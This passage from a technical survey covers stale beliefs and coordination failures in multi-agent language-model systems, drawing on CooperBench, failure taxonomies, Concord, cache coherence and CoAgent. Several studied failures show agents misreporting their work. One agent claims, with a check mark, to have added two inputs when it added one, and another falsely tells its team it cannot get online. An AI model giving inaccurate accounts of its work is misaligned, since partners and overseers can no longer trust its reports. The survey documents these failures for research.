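| All of them act within a fixed time of each other | Every message reaches all of them within a known spread of times |
| All of them act when their own clocks show an agreed time | Known limits on message delay and on differences between clocks |
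| All of them act eventually | Every message arrives eventually |
| If one acts, the others very probably do too | Messages get lost only with some known, limited probability |

If messages can be lost permanently, designers can't guarantee even that all agents will eventually act; they can only make it highly probable. If each message has an independent one-in-ten chance of being lost, the chance of losing all three copies of a message is one in a thousand. STEAM's leader repeats a request when it gets no answer within a time limit, but Tambe leaves the general problem of unreliable channels open.

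A teammate waiting for an abandoned task gets most of the benefit from one delivered message, because it can then stop waiting. An acknowledgement lets the sender stop resending the message. Further levels of knowledge, such as the teammate knowing that its acknowledgement arrived, matter mainly when acting alone is dangerous, as it is for the generals.

A commitment can also end without any message. Levesque and colleagues allow an agreement to include an expiry date, and Halpern and Moses point out that with a shared clock, everyone knows at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. If the scout's task had lapsed at five, the company could have stopped waiting then, whatever had happened to the scout. The agents need a small margin if their clocks differ. They also need a way to renew commitments that are still valid, and renewal can fail. In Amazon's 2025 outage, leases expired on servers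 that were still running.

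## Coding agents with wrong beliefs about their partners

Tambe's helicopter pilots reported changes to each other because their rules required it, whereas agents built on language models can write to each other in ordinary English and decide for themselves what to report. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well pairs of such agents cooperate on joint programming work. The pairs completed far fewer tasks than one agent doing both halves, and sending messages hardly changed that.

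### How CooperBench works

The benchmark, from Stanford University and the software company SAP, contains 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents each add a new feature to the same program. In one task, the agents extend a function that groups the items in a list, such as users by city. One agent adds an option that controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same group, and the other adds an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both have to edit the same few lines, and neither sees the other's assignment.

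The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and they are compatible. For every set of features, the researchers wrote a combined solution that passes all the tests. But in 77% of the tasks, the separate reference solutions conflict, so the agents need to agree on who changes what.

Each agent works on its own copy of the program and can't see its partner's edits. It can send messages at any time, and they appear in the partner's context at its next step. When both agents have finished, the version-control tool Git merges their changes. If the changes conflict because both agents edited the same lines, the test software first tries keeping both versions, then uses a small model to resolve trivial conflicts. A pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

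The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, no messages | Two agents with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 28 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 27 | 26 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36 | 15 | 14 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22 | 15 | 13 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6 | 3 | 5 |

The single agent knows both assignments, so part of the gap could come simply from splitting the work. In the paper's version for the October 2026 COLM conference, Khatua and colleagues compared the agents with pairs of human developers under the same constraints. The human pairs solved nine in ten tasks, while the agents solved about three in ten. Weak coding doesn't explain the gap either, because the best models failed as a pair about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone.

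In a small experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% for teams of two agents to 46.5% for teams of three and 30.0% for teams of four.

### What the messages achieved

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication, which reduced merge conflicts. When Git merged the changes on its own, GPT-5 pairs solved 13.9% of tasks without messages and 20.4% with them. After the automatic repairs, both figures rose to about 28%, so the messages had mostly prevented conflicts that the software could have repaired anyway.

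Pairs had a conflict in 29.4% of cases when an agent sent a plan in the first turn, and in 51.5% when neither did. Pairs that avoided conflicts mentioned more line numbers and file paths in their conversations.

Even when agents agree on where to edit, they can write incompatible code. In the grouping task, the agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about which lines each would change. The new option was supposed to treat "CA" and "ca" as the same by default, and the first agent's code did this. The second agent added both options to its own copy to avoid a conflict, but reported the opposite default. Neither agent noticed the mismatch, and the merged program failed. According to Khatua and colleagues, a single message stating the default value and asking the partner to copy it exactly would have prevented the failure.

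### Stale beliefs and beliefs that were never true

The second agent's belief about the default was wrong from the start, not stale, and comparing the two agents' code would have exposed the error.

Khatua and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the failed runs into ten types of symptom. Human experts independently labelled 50 runs and agreed with the model on 48. Some types, such as repetitive status messages, which made up 14.7%, are plainly not about staleness. The type closest to staleness is what the researchers call parameter flow, in which one agent changes how other code must call a function and its partner keeps building for the old form.

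In one example, a function named `edit_file` took the name of one file. One agent renamed it `edit_files`, made it accept several files, and told its partner. The partner replied that it would continue from the state it could see, where the function was unchanged. After the merge, the program passed a list of files to code that expected a single name, and the command failed.

Here the partner's reading of the function was correct at first but went out of date. The partner also had a message reporting the change. Rereading the file fixed the shop agent's stale reading, but it would not have helped here because the partner's own copy still contained the old function. The partner needed either to trust the message or to see the other agent's code.

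In another pair's failure, one agent said it would add two new inputs to the code that sets up an object, and later reported, with a check mark, that both were in place. The merged code had only one, and the program crashed when another part supplied the missing input. The belief that both inputs existed was never true. The partner's earlier belief that the agent meant to add both may have been true at first and then gone stale, but the messages don't show whether that happened. Under a joint commitment like those of Tambe's pilots, the agent would have had to report that it was dropping part of the job.

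Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs themselves to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent had clearly announced what it was doing, but its partner acted as if the agent weren't doing it. Broken commitments caused 32% of the failures, and communication breakdowns, such as unanswered direct questions, caused 26%.

Some of the 42% are probably stale beliefs, since the partner was relying on the program as it stood at the start. But many of these agents failed to predict what the merge would produce, which is a different problem from missing a change that has already happened. The announced code existed only in another agent's workspace and the merged program did not exist yet, so there was no current version to check against and no owner of the combined result. In one case, an agent converted a class to a new form and assured its partner that the merge would combine their work cleanly.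 Git reported no conflicts, but the merged code lacked the partner's additions.

The researchers suspect that training contributes to this, though the benchmark did not test that hypothesis. Developers train models to be cautious about claims they can't check, which makes sense when a user may be misleading them. An agent on a separate copy can't check anything its partner reports, so it tends to fall back on what it can see. In the Stanford HAI article *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, Zhu attributes the problem more broadly to models learning in training not to use language socially.

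The successful pairs divided the file into exact line ranges, or one agent proposed two complete divisions of the work and the other picked one. Both agents confirmed the agreement before starting. These habits were rare, and better prompts produced only marginal gains. Khatua and colleagues recommend that agents test the combined code before declaring it safe, and that they paste the exact first line of a new function into their messages so that the partner has something definite to build on. The pasted line is a premise that the partner can later check against the merged code, though it can still go stale if its author edits the function.

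### How common staleness is in recorded failures

Later studies of agent failures often refer to the 2025 Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which sorts 14 failure modes into three groups. *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) describes its public dataset, which holds 1,642 annotated runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. The models include GPT-4o and CodeLlama, which are now old. To check the definitions, three annotators independently labelled 15 runs and reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

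| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

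At least four of the modes could include staleness, though none is specific to it. An agent that loses recent history falls back on an earlier state of the conversation. An agent that withholds news of a change leaves its teammate with an old belief, and one that ignores such news keeps its own. A missing check leaves all of these errors uncaught. However, the same modes also cover failures in which nothing changed, such as when an agent ignores a teammate who is correcting a simple misreading. Adding up the four modes would therefore not give a rate for staleness. The total would not be a safe upper limit either, because stale facts could also cause a task to drift or a check to give the wrong result.

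Ishfaq and Melo went through 242 runs with labels from the misalignment group, looking for cases where one agent had failed to take account of what another knew, believed or intended. Only 39 contained a case clear enough to turn into a test question. Many of the others involved tool or protocol failures, repetitive loops, or conflicts caused by the framework's settings.

The share of clear cases ranged from 28 of 53 runs with GPT-4o to none of 86 with CodeLlama, both in the same framework. Ishfaq and Melo warn against attributing this to the models' abilities, since the runs also differed in other ways. Their criteria don't distinguish a belief that had gone stale from one that was never right, and in both of their worked examples the belief was never right. In one, a supervising agent worked with account passwords although the agent handling Spotify needed an access token. In the other,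 a programming agent misunderstood the format of a scheduling command and the testing agent didn't correct the mistake.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, October 2026) derives 20 failure modes from more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, each with private files and tools. The runs used recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the paper's four categories covers agents that act on "a wrong or stale picture" of what the other side holds, so it groups stale beliefs with other wrong ones. The failure mode called temporal-validity failure concerns time, and includes acting on an approval that has lapsed or misjudging when a new policy takes effect. This is the closest any of these taxonomies comes to a separate label for staleness, but it covers permissions and rules, not files or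 a partner's plans.

Shekkizhar and colleagues also report that a lead agent often filed its result before teammates had answered its questions, and that this happened more often in larger teams. In one legal task, a specialist holding an expert report sent its assessment to the leader after the leader had already filed. The leader's information was incomplete rather than stale, but the consequence is much the same, because available information didn't reach the leader before it decided.

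Most strikingly, they found no run in which an agent went back to a source on its own initiative to check a teammate's factual claim. In one task, the only agent with web access tried its built-in browsing tool, found it blocked, and told the team that it couldn't get online. It could have gotten online through another tool, as a different agent in the same position did. The team accepted the report and scored zero.

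That belief was false from the start, but an agent that never goes back to a source will also miss later changes to it. Some agents did compare records with each other. In one contract negotiation, the buyer's agent read out the terms it was about to file so that both agents' copies would match. This resembles validation at commit, but the agents checked their copies only against each other, so they would not have caught a change to the price list that both copies were based on.

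Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 failed debates, in which several models discuss a question over multiple rounds and settle on an answer. None of their six main categories is about outdated information, partly because the question and its correct answer stay the same throughout a debate. However, a model's own position can go out of date after others have corrected it. In 94.9% of the failed debates, models failed to recover from an error or take up a correction, which suggests that they often keep an old view even after seeing a better one. The models were mostly small or older ones that anyone can download.

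None of these studies provides a rate for staleness, and the existing tests may not be able to. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) reviews several benchmarks for multi-agent work and concludes that their designs can't separate stale shared context from weak coding, duplicated effort or bad handoffs. CooperBench's labelling rules probably lead to an undercount of staleness, because a failure counts as one of coordination only if there is evidence of it in the conversation. If the evidence is only in the code, as when an agent silently relies on an old version of a function, the failure counts as an ordinary programming error.

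To count stale assumptions, researchers would need to log what each agent read, when that information changed, and when the agent acted. An annotator with only a transcript can see that a belief was false when the agent used it, but often can't tell whether it had ever been true.

### Newer models and other ways of dividing work

CooperBench's original results are for models from 2025. *Relic* (2026), which presents a system for lasting teams of agents, includes a newer comparison. On 47 feature pairs, a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent solved 26, and two agents working as equals solved 13. The newer model coded better, but splitting the work still halved its results. With the Relic system, two agents using the same model solved 28. The lead of two over the single agent is too small to mean much, but the improvement from 13 is large, so how a team is organised evidently matters as well as the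 model.

CooperBench (2026), the benchmark's project site, reported results for GPT-5.5 in May. In one arrangement, both agents could use Git to fetch each other's changes as they worked, which should help against stale beliefs because each agent can read its partner's current code. The agents still lost track of who was responsible for which feature. In 32% of the pairs, they copied from each other until their patches were identical, with both solving one feature and the other feature lost.

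In another arrangement, a lead agent combined the work. The agents' changes conflicted in 79% of pairs, but most of those pairs succeeded after the lead merged their work. Most of the remaining failures were broken or partial merges by the lead. According to the site, agents could write the features but had trouble combining them.

In CooperBench's *CooperAgents*, a report from June 2026, agents did best on closely connected tasks when they worked in sequence, with one agent finishing and saving its changes before the next started from the result. The main failure was that the second agent silently broke the first one's feature while adding its own. To address this, the first agent published a check that the second agent's work had to pass. Every method in which agents worked simultaneously did worse on these tasks.

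A published check turns an assumption into a test that software can run. The second agent doesn't have to remember or believe anything about the first feature, because the check fails if the feature stops working. However, the check covers only what the first agent thought to test. If the customer changes the requirement in the meantime, the check will keep enforcing the old one. Working in sequence also loses the time two agents could save by working in parallel.

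Teams don't always do worse than single agents. *TeamBench* (May 2026) gives each role its own workspace and tools and compares a full team with one agent on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best scores, 37.8% as a team and 35.6% alone. Weaker models often gained much more from a team. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by 20 percentage points and GPT-5.4 by 15.6, though two smaller models lost about 5 points each. *TeamBench* suggests that dividing roles helps when a single agent can't plan the job well, but adds ways to fail when that agent can already do most of the work.

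The strongest models do better in games. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026), coding agents scored up to 21.93 out of 25 at two-player Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Earlier methods based on language models had reached 17.5. Specialised game-playing programs still did better with partners of their own kind, but the coding agents did significantly better with one unfamiliar partner. Weaker models coordinated less well. However, in Hanabi, unlike in programming, both players see every move on a shared table, so neither has to rely on an old copy of the game.

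For larger coding projects, developers are trying to reduce how much agents need to know about each other. *Claim Plane* (2026) describes two existing systems that do this. CAID has a central manager that plans the work around the dependencies between its parts, gives agents separate workspaces, and combines their results in a structured way. Co-Coder treats the program as a network of parts and divides it so that agents can work in parallel with little need to communicate.

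*Claim Plane* itself starts once the tasks exist. Agents declare what they intend to change, and the system decides whether their declarations are compatible. Declarations can grow during the work, since an agent often discovers only halfway through that it has to edit another file. By July 2026, the designers had planned a test on 30 CooperBench pairs but had not run it.

With either a manager or declared intentions, agents no longer have to work out from conversation who is editing what. But the code an agent has read can still change while it works, because an agent that edits only its own files may depend on a function in another agent's.

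## A file that changes after an agent has read it

The runtime can track what each agent has read and correct the agent's copy when the source changes. Concord, from the University of Hong Kong, does this for tool results in a model's context, such as the outdated free-shipping figure.

Liu and colleagues put their definition of a stale observation into symbols by numbering the agent's steps. If the agent reads a source R at step i, the result is an observation, oᵢ, which the runtime adds to the context. Let Cⱼ be the context just before step j, and readⱼ(R) what a read of the same source would return at that step. The observation is stale at step j if it is still in the context and differs from that new read:

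oᵢ ∈ Cⱼ and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)

The definition compares contents, so if someone changes the threshold to 50 and then back to 100, the agent's reading of 100 stops being stale. Any difference counts, even a corrected typo that doesn't affect the answer. The definition covers only tool results, not what the agent has concluded from them.

### How Concord repairs a reading

When a tool result enters the context, Concord records its source, the source's version, the part that the agent read (such as lines 10 to 20 of a file), and where the text sits in the context. It also keeps an index from each source to the readings that came from it. Changes arrive as file names, so Concord uses this index to find every affected reading, which may be in several agents' contexts.

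The second step is to detect changes. A file's version is a fingerprint of its contents. The prototype monitors the tool that agents use to edit files, and when an edit changes a file's fingerprint, the prototype looks up the readings from that file. An edit to line 200 doesn't affect a reading of lines 10 to 20.

Concord then repairs the affected text by refreshing it from the source, attaching a warning, leaving it out of later prompts, or making the agent read the source again before continuing. Developers choose a policy for each kind of source. The prototype bases its choice on the size of the change, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. It overwrites the old passage if the old and new passages score at least 0.78 on a similarity measure, or if they have the same number of tokens and differ in at most two tokens or a fifth of them, whichever is more. It would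 normally overwrite a single line in which 100 had changed to 50. After a larger change, Concord removes the old text and requires the agent to read the source again.

Matching changes to the lines an agent read keeps Concord from discarding readings that are still valid. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (Wu, 2026) measured how much this matters for agents that save fixes for errors from online services. When a change to the data made agents discard every fix saved from the same table, five of seven models never succeeded on the first try afterwards. Discarding only the fixes for the changed row increased the share of fixes that models applied on the first attempt by up to 66.7 percentage points, though at least one model didn't improve. The labels needed for this made the service's responses 15% longer.

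Narrow matching has a weakness too. If someone overrides the threshold by adding a line further down the shop's file, the line the agent read is unchanged. Concord would still treat the reading as valid, although the agent's answer would be wrong.

A version label can also change when the file hasn't. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), a study of working memory in coding agents, describes a run in which the version counter went up every time the agent read a file. One such read caused the system to mark five good tool results as out of date. A fingerprint of the file's contents, as in Concord, avoids this because it changes only when the contents do.

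### The 40-task experiment

Liu and colleagues tested Concord on 40 questions from HotpotQA, a public question set in which each answer combines facts from several documents. They saved the documents as files and altered one or more key facts, such as a date or a name. The agent could search and read the files but could not run other programs. As soon as the agent read an altered passage, a script restored the original text. The agent's context then held a false fact that the file no longer contained. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the original documents.

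The researchers compared five conditions. In the first, the agent got no help. In the second, the runtime added an alert naming the modified file. In the third, the agent had a tool that showed the old and new text side by side (a diff), and it couldn't answer until it had looked at the latest diff. The fourth condition was Concord. In the fifth, the files were correct from the start, which showed how well the models could do when nothing changed.

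| Condition | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens, all three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 1.56 million |
| Alert | 26 | 23 | 31 | 1.66 million |
| Required diff | 36 | 31 | 38 | 2.65 million |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1.42 million |
| No change to the files | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0.92 million |

Concord used 46% fewer tokens than the required diff and slightly fewer than runs with no help, but about 55% more than runs in which nothing changed.

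A perfect score on 40 tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7% on similar tasks. The benchmark may also be easier than the shop's problem, because a model can't have learned the shop's new shipping threshold in training. HotpotQA is public and its original facts are true, so a model may sometimes have learned the right answer in training, which could explain some of the correct answers in the runs without help.

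### Why an alert was not enough

Liu and colleagues examined GLM's runs in detail. The agent answered correctly in 17 of the 18 tasks where it read a file again after the alert. In eight tasks it saw the alert but didn't read the file again, and it got only two right. In the other 14, the alert came only when the agent was already trying to answer, and it got four right.

The alert worked when it led the agent to reread the file, but that happened in fewer than half of the tasks. The alert named the file without giving the new text or telling the agent to reread it. A more explicit alert might have worked better, but the experiment didn't include one.

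The required diff showed GLM the new text, but it still got nine of the 40 questions wrong. The false fact was still in its context, alongside the correction. Guo and colleagues found similar failures when models had a full history of updates and picked an old value. Each call to the diff tool also took an extra step, and in 21 tasks the agent called it at least twice. Concord's agent averaged 1.3 file reads per task, compared with 2.25 for the diff.

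Some coding tools check whether a file has changed, but only when an agent edits it. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits a file by replacing an exact piece of text. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, if the file has changed since the model last read it, the edit can still go through if the old text appears exactly once in the current file. The model then gets a note that the file contains other changes. If the old text doesn't match, the model has to read the file again. An agent that tried to change the threshold from 100 to 120 would therefore find out that the threshold was now 50. But answering a customer involves no edit, so this check would not catch the shop agent's mistake. Users can also ask Claude to watch a folder for changes, which gives the model a notice much like the alert in the experiment.

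Updating the record of what an agent has read doesn't help unless the model also redoes its work. Khan tested software that fetched the current version and updated the read record but left the model's output unchanged. The final data was just as corrupt as without read tracking. Validation at commit can then pass when it should fail, because the read set lists the new version while the output is still based on the old one.

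### What Concord misses and what repairs cost

The prototype detects only edits made through the tool it watches. If a shop employee changed the threshold in an ordinary text editor, Concord would not detect the change. Liu and colleagues suggest using the operating system's file notifications to catch these edits. For remote sources, Concord could check for a new version at intervals or subscribe to change notices from the server. Each of these takes extra work, and checking at intervals can miss rapid changes.

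The benchmark also changed files between the model's steps. In real use, a file may change while the model is writing its final answer, and catching that would require validation at commit. Liu and colleagues have not yet tested Concord with several agents working at once, repeated changes, or sources other than files.

Concord also does not correct summaries, plans or decisions based on an old reading. After a repair, the context may contain the right figure followed by a conclusion that contradicts it, and nothing ensures that the model will detect the conflict. If the agent has already passed on the conclusion without the reading, Concord has nothing to repair in the next agent's context.

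Changing earlier text can also be expensive. AI providers save their processed version of the start of a context to avoid reprocessing it at every step, but they can reuse it only up to the first change. In Claude Code, for example, Anthropic explains that a change to the opening instructions makes everything saved after them unusable. If Concord corrects a figure near the beginning of a long context, the provider may have to reprocess nearly all of the text. Adding the correction at the end avoids this but leaves the old figure in place, as the diff did. The experiment's token totals don't show the price difference between saved and newly processed text.

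Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a ready-made feature that removes the oldest tool results from Claude's context. Each removal invalidates part of the cached text, so the company advises removing enough at once to make that worthwhile. Once the context passes 100,000 tokens, the feature normally keeps only the three latest tool results. It doesn't check whether the sources have changed, so it can delete an accurate result and keep a stale one.

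### Cache coherence and the four MESI states

Concord's approach resembles cache coherence, which keeps copies of data consistent inside a computer. Each processor has a cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of data from main memory. When one processor changes its copy, the copies in other caches become stale.

A common solution is the MESI protocol, named after the four states that a block of cached data can be in.

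| State | Meaning | Can the processor write to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Modified | This is the only valid cached copy, and it is newer than main memory | Yes |
| Exclusive | This is the only cached copy, and it matches main memory | Yes |
| Shared | Other caches may have copies, and all match main memory | Only after invalidating the other copies |
| Invalid | The processor can't use this copy | Only after fetching the block and invalidating other copies |

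Suppose processor A reads a block containing the number 100. No other cache has it, so A's copy is Exclusive. When processor B reads the same block, both copies become Shared. To change the number to 50, A first sends a signal that makes B's copy Invalid, and A's copy becomes Modified. The next time B needs the number, A supplies the 50 to B and main memory, and both caches' copies become Shared again.

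The signal marks B's copy as out of date but doesn't contain the new number. This saves work if A changes the number several times before B needs it, or if B never needs it again. Some protocols instead send every new value to all caches that have a copy.

A processor can't read an Invalid block, but a language model can use anything in its context, including text with a warning attached. Removing stale text is therefore closer to the hardware rule than adding an alert. Cache coherence doesn't redo calculations that used the old value. If B has already added 100 to a running total, invalidating its copy doesn't change the total. Similarly, correcting an agent's observation doesn't change its plan.

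Yu and colleagues point out that consistency for agents also has to cover what an agent should do when it reads conflicting or outdated records. They consider this harder than in hardware, partly because conflicts between agents are often about meaning. Two plans can be incompatible even if they have no words in common, and a cache protocol can't detect that.

### Token Coherence for shared documents

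Token Coherence, a protocol Parakhin published in March 2026, applies the MESI states to documents that several agents share. A central coordinator tracks the current version of each document and the state of each agent's copy. An agent with a valid copy can read it without fetching it again. To change a document, an agent must first get exclusive write access. By default, the other copies become invalid when the agent commits its new version, and the other agents fetch that version the next time they read the document.

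The main aim is to save tokens. Suppose n agents work for S steps, and the system sends a shared document to every agent at every step. That takes n × S transmissions. With invalidation, each agent fetches the document at most once at the start and once after each of its W changes, or n × (1 + W) times in total. Parakhin uses a looser limit of n × (n + W), which gives a minimum saving of

1 − (n + W) / S

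With four agents, 40 steps and two changes, the saving is at least 1 − 6/40, or 85%. In Parakhin's simulations, the average saving was 95% for this case and 84% with about 20 changes per document. The simulations used randomly generated reads and writes, without any language models. All these savings are relative to a system that sends every document to every agent at every step. A system that lets agents fetch documents only when they need them would save less.

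Parakhin's software package, *agent-coherence* (Parakhin, 2026), includes benchmarks that run real LangGraph workflows. The reductions in text moved were smaller: 69% for a planning task with 12 reads per write, 47% for a code review with eight reads to three writes, and 29% for a task with eight reads to four writes. These tests used a stand-in for the language model, so they did not measure whether agents made fewer mistakes. Neither set of results shows how the protocol affects live models.

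Token Coherence ensures that an agent's next read is current, so it can't help the shop agent, which answers without reading again. Concord repairs stale content that an earlier read left in the context, so a system could use both.

Later versions of the package focused more on preventing stale writes. By version 0.9.3, in June 2026, *agent-coherence* refused changes from an agent with an outdated copy and made it fetch the current one first. An agent writes under a temporary lease, and Parakhin found that on overloaded cloud machines a 30-second lease could expire while a model was still generating a valid change. To block late writes, the package keeps a number, much like Kleppmann's fencing token, and raises it whenever it takes back a lease.

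Version 0.9.2 fixed a mistake in the code that handled competing writes to files. Another agent could commit a change between two of the program's steps, so that the program paired the old contents with the new version number. The version check then passed, and the other agent's change was lost without an error. Parakhin had checked the protocol in TLA+, and it was sound. As in Amazon's outage, the flaw was in the surrounding code. The corrected code takes the contents and the version number from a single read and checks them against a fingerprint.

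The package's guarantees apply only to agents that write through the same coordinator on one machine. An agent on another machine, or a person editing the file directly, can still change it without the coordinator detecting the change.

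## Two agents working on one live server cluster

Two agents can both act on accurate readings and still leave a shared system in a state that neither would have produced alone. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded such a failure on a live Kubernetes test cluster, then repeated the same work under several coordination methods.

The cluster ran an application made up of several services. Each service starts from an image, which is a package of its software. A Kubernetes record called a deployment specifies which image a service uses and how many copies of the service to run. A faulty update had given three services, including one called geo, the wrong image. One agent, the repair agent, had to find every affected deployment and restore the right image. Its task came from AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark in which agents deal with faults in running software.

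A second agent, the release agent, was preparing a canary for geo. A canary is a trial deployment that later gets a small share of real traffic, so that engineers can spot problems before they reach all users. The agent had to read geo's current image and create a deployment called geo-canary with the same image and no running copies yet.

| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4.5 s | The repair agent lists the deployments | It finds three with the wrong image |
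| 4.5 s | The release agent reads geo's image | It gets the bad image |
| 6.1 s | The release agent creates the canary | The canary has the bad image |
| 8.2 s | The repair agent fixes the three deployments | The canary still has the bad image |

Both agents reported success. The canary had no running copies, so it triggered no alarm, and the bad image would have reached users only at the next release.

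Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would have done no better, because every step was right when the agent took it. That is true of the four steps in the table, but the repair agent's closing check listed the new canary, and the agent judged it outside the incident. An agent that looked up the canary's image at that point could have found the mistake.

### What serializability means

If the repair agent had finished before the release agent started, the canary would have copied the good image. If the release agent had gone first, the repair agent would have found the canary as a fourth wrong deployment and fixed it. Either order would have left the canary with the good image, and the recorded run matches neither.

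A run is *serializable* if it is equivalent to one in which the agents work one at a time, in some order. Lyu and colleagues count two runs as equivalent if every read returns the same result in both and every item ends up in the same state.

Database engineers test this by working out what must have come first. The release agent read geo's image before the repair agent changed it, so the release agent must come first. But the repair agent listed the deployments before the canary existed, so the repair agent must come first. Drawn as arrows between the two agents, these requirements form a loop. A run with no such loop is serializable.

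### Why separate write areas did not help

Developers often try to prevent conflicts by giving each agent its own area to change. For example, agents in Claude Code's agent teams are told to work on separate sets of files. The two agents on the cluster already worked this way, since the repair agent changed only existing deployments and the release agent only created a new one, but the trouble came from what they read. The canary was also supposed to match geo, and because the two deployments were in different agents' areas, neither agent could ensure the match alone.

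Dividing up the tasks doesn't help either. In one project Anthropic describes, parallel Claude agents claimed tasks by writing text files to a shared folder. That stops two agents from doing the same job, but it wouldn't stop one agent from repairing geo while another prepares its canary, because those are different jobs.

Agents can also work on separate copies and merge them at the end, which can work well for programming. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites results for CAID, whose coding agents work this way. CAID scored 63.3%, compared with 55.5% for agents in a shared workspace and 57.2% for a single agent. But nobody can copy a live cluster, let two agents change the copies, and merge the results. Even if they could, an ordinary text merge would have accepted the changes in this example, because they affect different deployments.

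*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) lists Kubernetes' built-in version check among the ways to validate before a commit, but the check covers only one object at a time. Nobody else had changed the three deployments that the repair agent updated, and the canary was new and had no earlier version, so the check would have found no conflict.

Checking the release agent's premise just before it created the canary would not have caught the problem, because geo still had the bad image at 6.1 seconds. The premise went stale about two seconds after the agent acted on it. The repair agent, however, acted on a list of deployments that was already out of date, since it lacked the canary. A runtime can catch the failure by validating that list as a whole, or by rechecking the release agent's readings when its entire task ends. Checking each action only against the items it names is not enough.

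### The same work under locking and restarting

Databases have two standard ways to guarantee serializability. One is *two-phase locking*, in which a program takes a shared lock on an item before reading it and an exclusive lock before writing to it. Many programs can hold a shared lock on the same item at once, but an exclusive lock prevents any other program from reading or writing the item. The program keeps all its locks until it commits, so no other program can change anything it has read until then.

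Under *optimistic concurrency control*, programs take no locks. The system records what each program reads and keeps the program's changes in a private buffer. When the program tries to commit, the system checks whether another program has since changed any of the data it read. If not, the buffered changes take effect together. Otherwise the system discards them and the program starts again.

Both methods suit databases because a transaction usually takes milliseconds, but an agent may hold a lock for minutes while its model generates text, and a restart discards all of that work. Agents also search whole code repositories or list everything on a cluster, so they lock many items under the first method and risk many conflicts under the second.

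On a live cluster, an agent often has to see the effect of a change before it can decide what to do next, so the runtime can't keep the change in a private buffer. The runtime also can't always undo a change that has taken effect. Lyu and colleagues worked around this in the locking test with the undo scripts they had built for CoAgent.

| Method | Time | Canary's final image |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Good |
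| Both at once, no coordination | 31.8 s | Bad |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Good |
| Optimistic control with restart | 63.7 s | Good |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Good |

With locking, both agents began by reading widely and collected many shared locks. The release agent then tried to create the canary, but the repair agent's lock on the list of deployments blocked it. The repair agent tried to change geo, but the release agent held a shared lock on it. After about 16 seconds the agents were deadlocked, each waiting for the other. The runtime broke the deadlock by making the release agent give up its locks and start again. The repair agent's lock on geo then blocked the release agent's first read, so it waited again until the repair agent finished. In all, the release agent was idle for about 21 seconds and redid all its work.

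With optimistic control, neither agent waited. But the release agent had started by surveying the whole cluster, so all three repairs conflicted with its read set. The repair agent committed first, and the release agent failed its check and lost about 32 seconds of work. The check didn't identify which reading was out of date, so the release agent surveyed the whole cluster again.

This last cost depends partly on the system's design. Yang and colleagues describe error messages that name the file and the agent involved in a conflict, so that an agent can adapt instead of just retrying. They also suggest that a runtime could interrupt a model as soon as its readings become invalid, so that it doesn't continue an attempt that is bound to fail. The runtime would need a way to stop generation safely and restore an earlier state.

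### How CoAgent's notices work

CoAgent is software that sits between the agents and the cluster and handles every tool call. In the replay, the repair agent's change to geo took effect after 15.7 seconds. CoAgent had recorded that the release agent had read geo's image, so it added a notice with the new value to that agent's context. Neither agent stopped, and at its next step the release agent read geo again, concluded that only the canary's image was affected, and corrected it with one command. The correction was finished 6.4 seconds after the change, compared with about 29 seconds for the full restart under optimistic control. The run used 1.2 times as many tokens as one in which the agents worked in turn.

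Lyu and colleagues show that if every agent is notified whenever something it has read changes, the notifications can go on forever. Suppose two numbers, x and y, both start at 16. One agent has to set x to half of y, and the other has to set y to half of x. If they work in turn, the first sets x to 8, the second sets y to 4, and both are finished.

If the two agents start together, both read 16 and write 8. Each then gets a notice that the other number has changed to 8, so each corrects its own to 4. Two more notices follow, and both write 2. Every correction makes the other agent's result wrong again, even though both are responding properly. More capable models would not help, because nothing determines which agent should stop.

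CoAgent's protocol settles this by giving each agent a rank before it starts. The agents run at the same time, but the result must match what they would have produced one at a time, in order of rank. Notices go only from earlier agents to later ones. In the example, both agents again write 8. The second then gets a notice that x is 8 and changes y to 4. The first gets no notice and is finished, so the result is the same as when they worked in turn.

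Reads have to follow the order too. An agent sees changes by agents ranked before it but not by those ranked after it, which Lyu and colleagues call a *filtered read*. In the replay, the repair agent was ranked first. If the release agent had been ranked first and had read geo's image just after the repair, CoAgent would have given it the old, bad image, because that is what it would have seen had it actually run first. The repair agent would then have received a notice about the new canary and could have fixed it along with the others.

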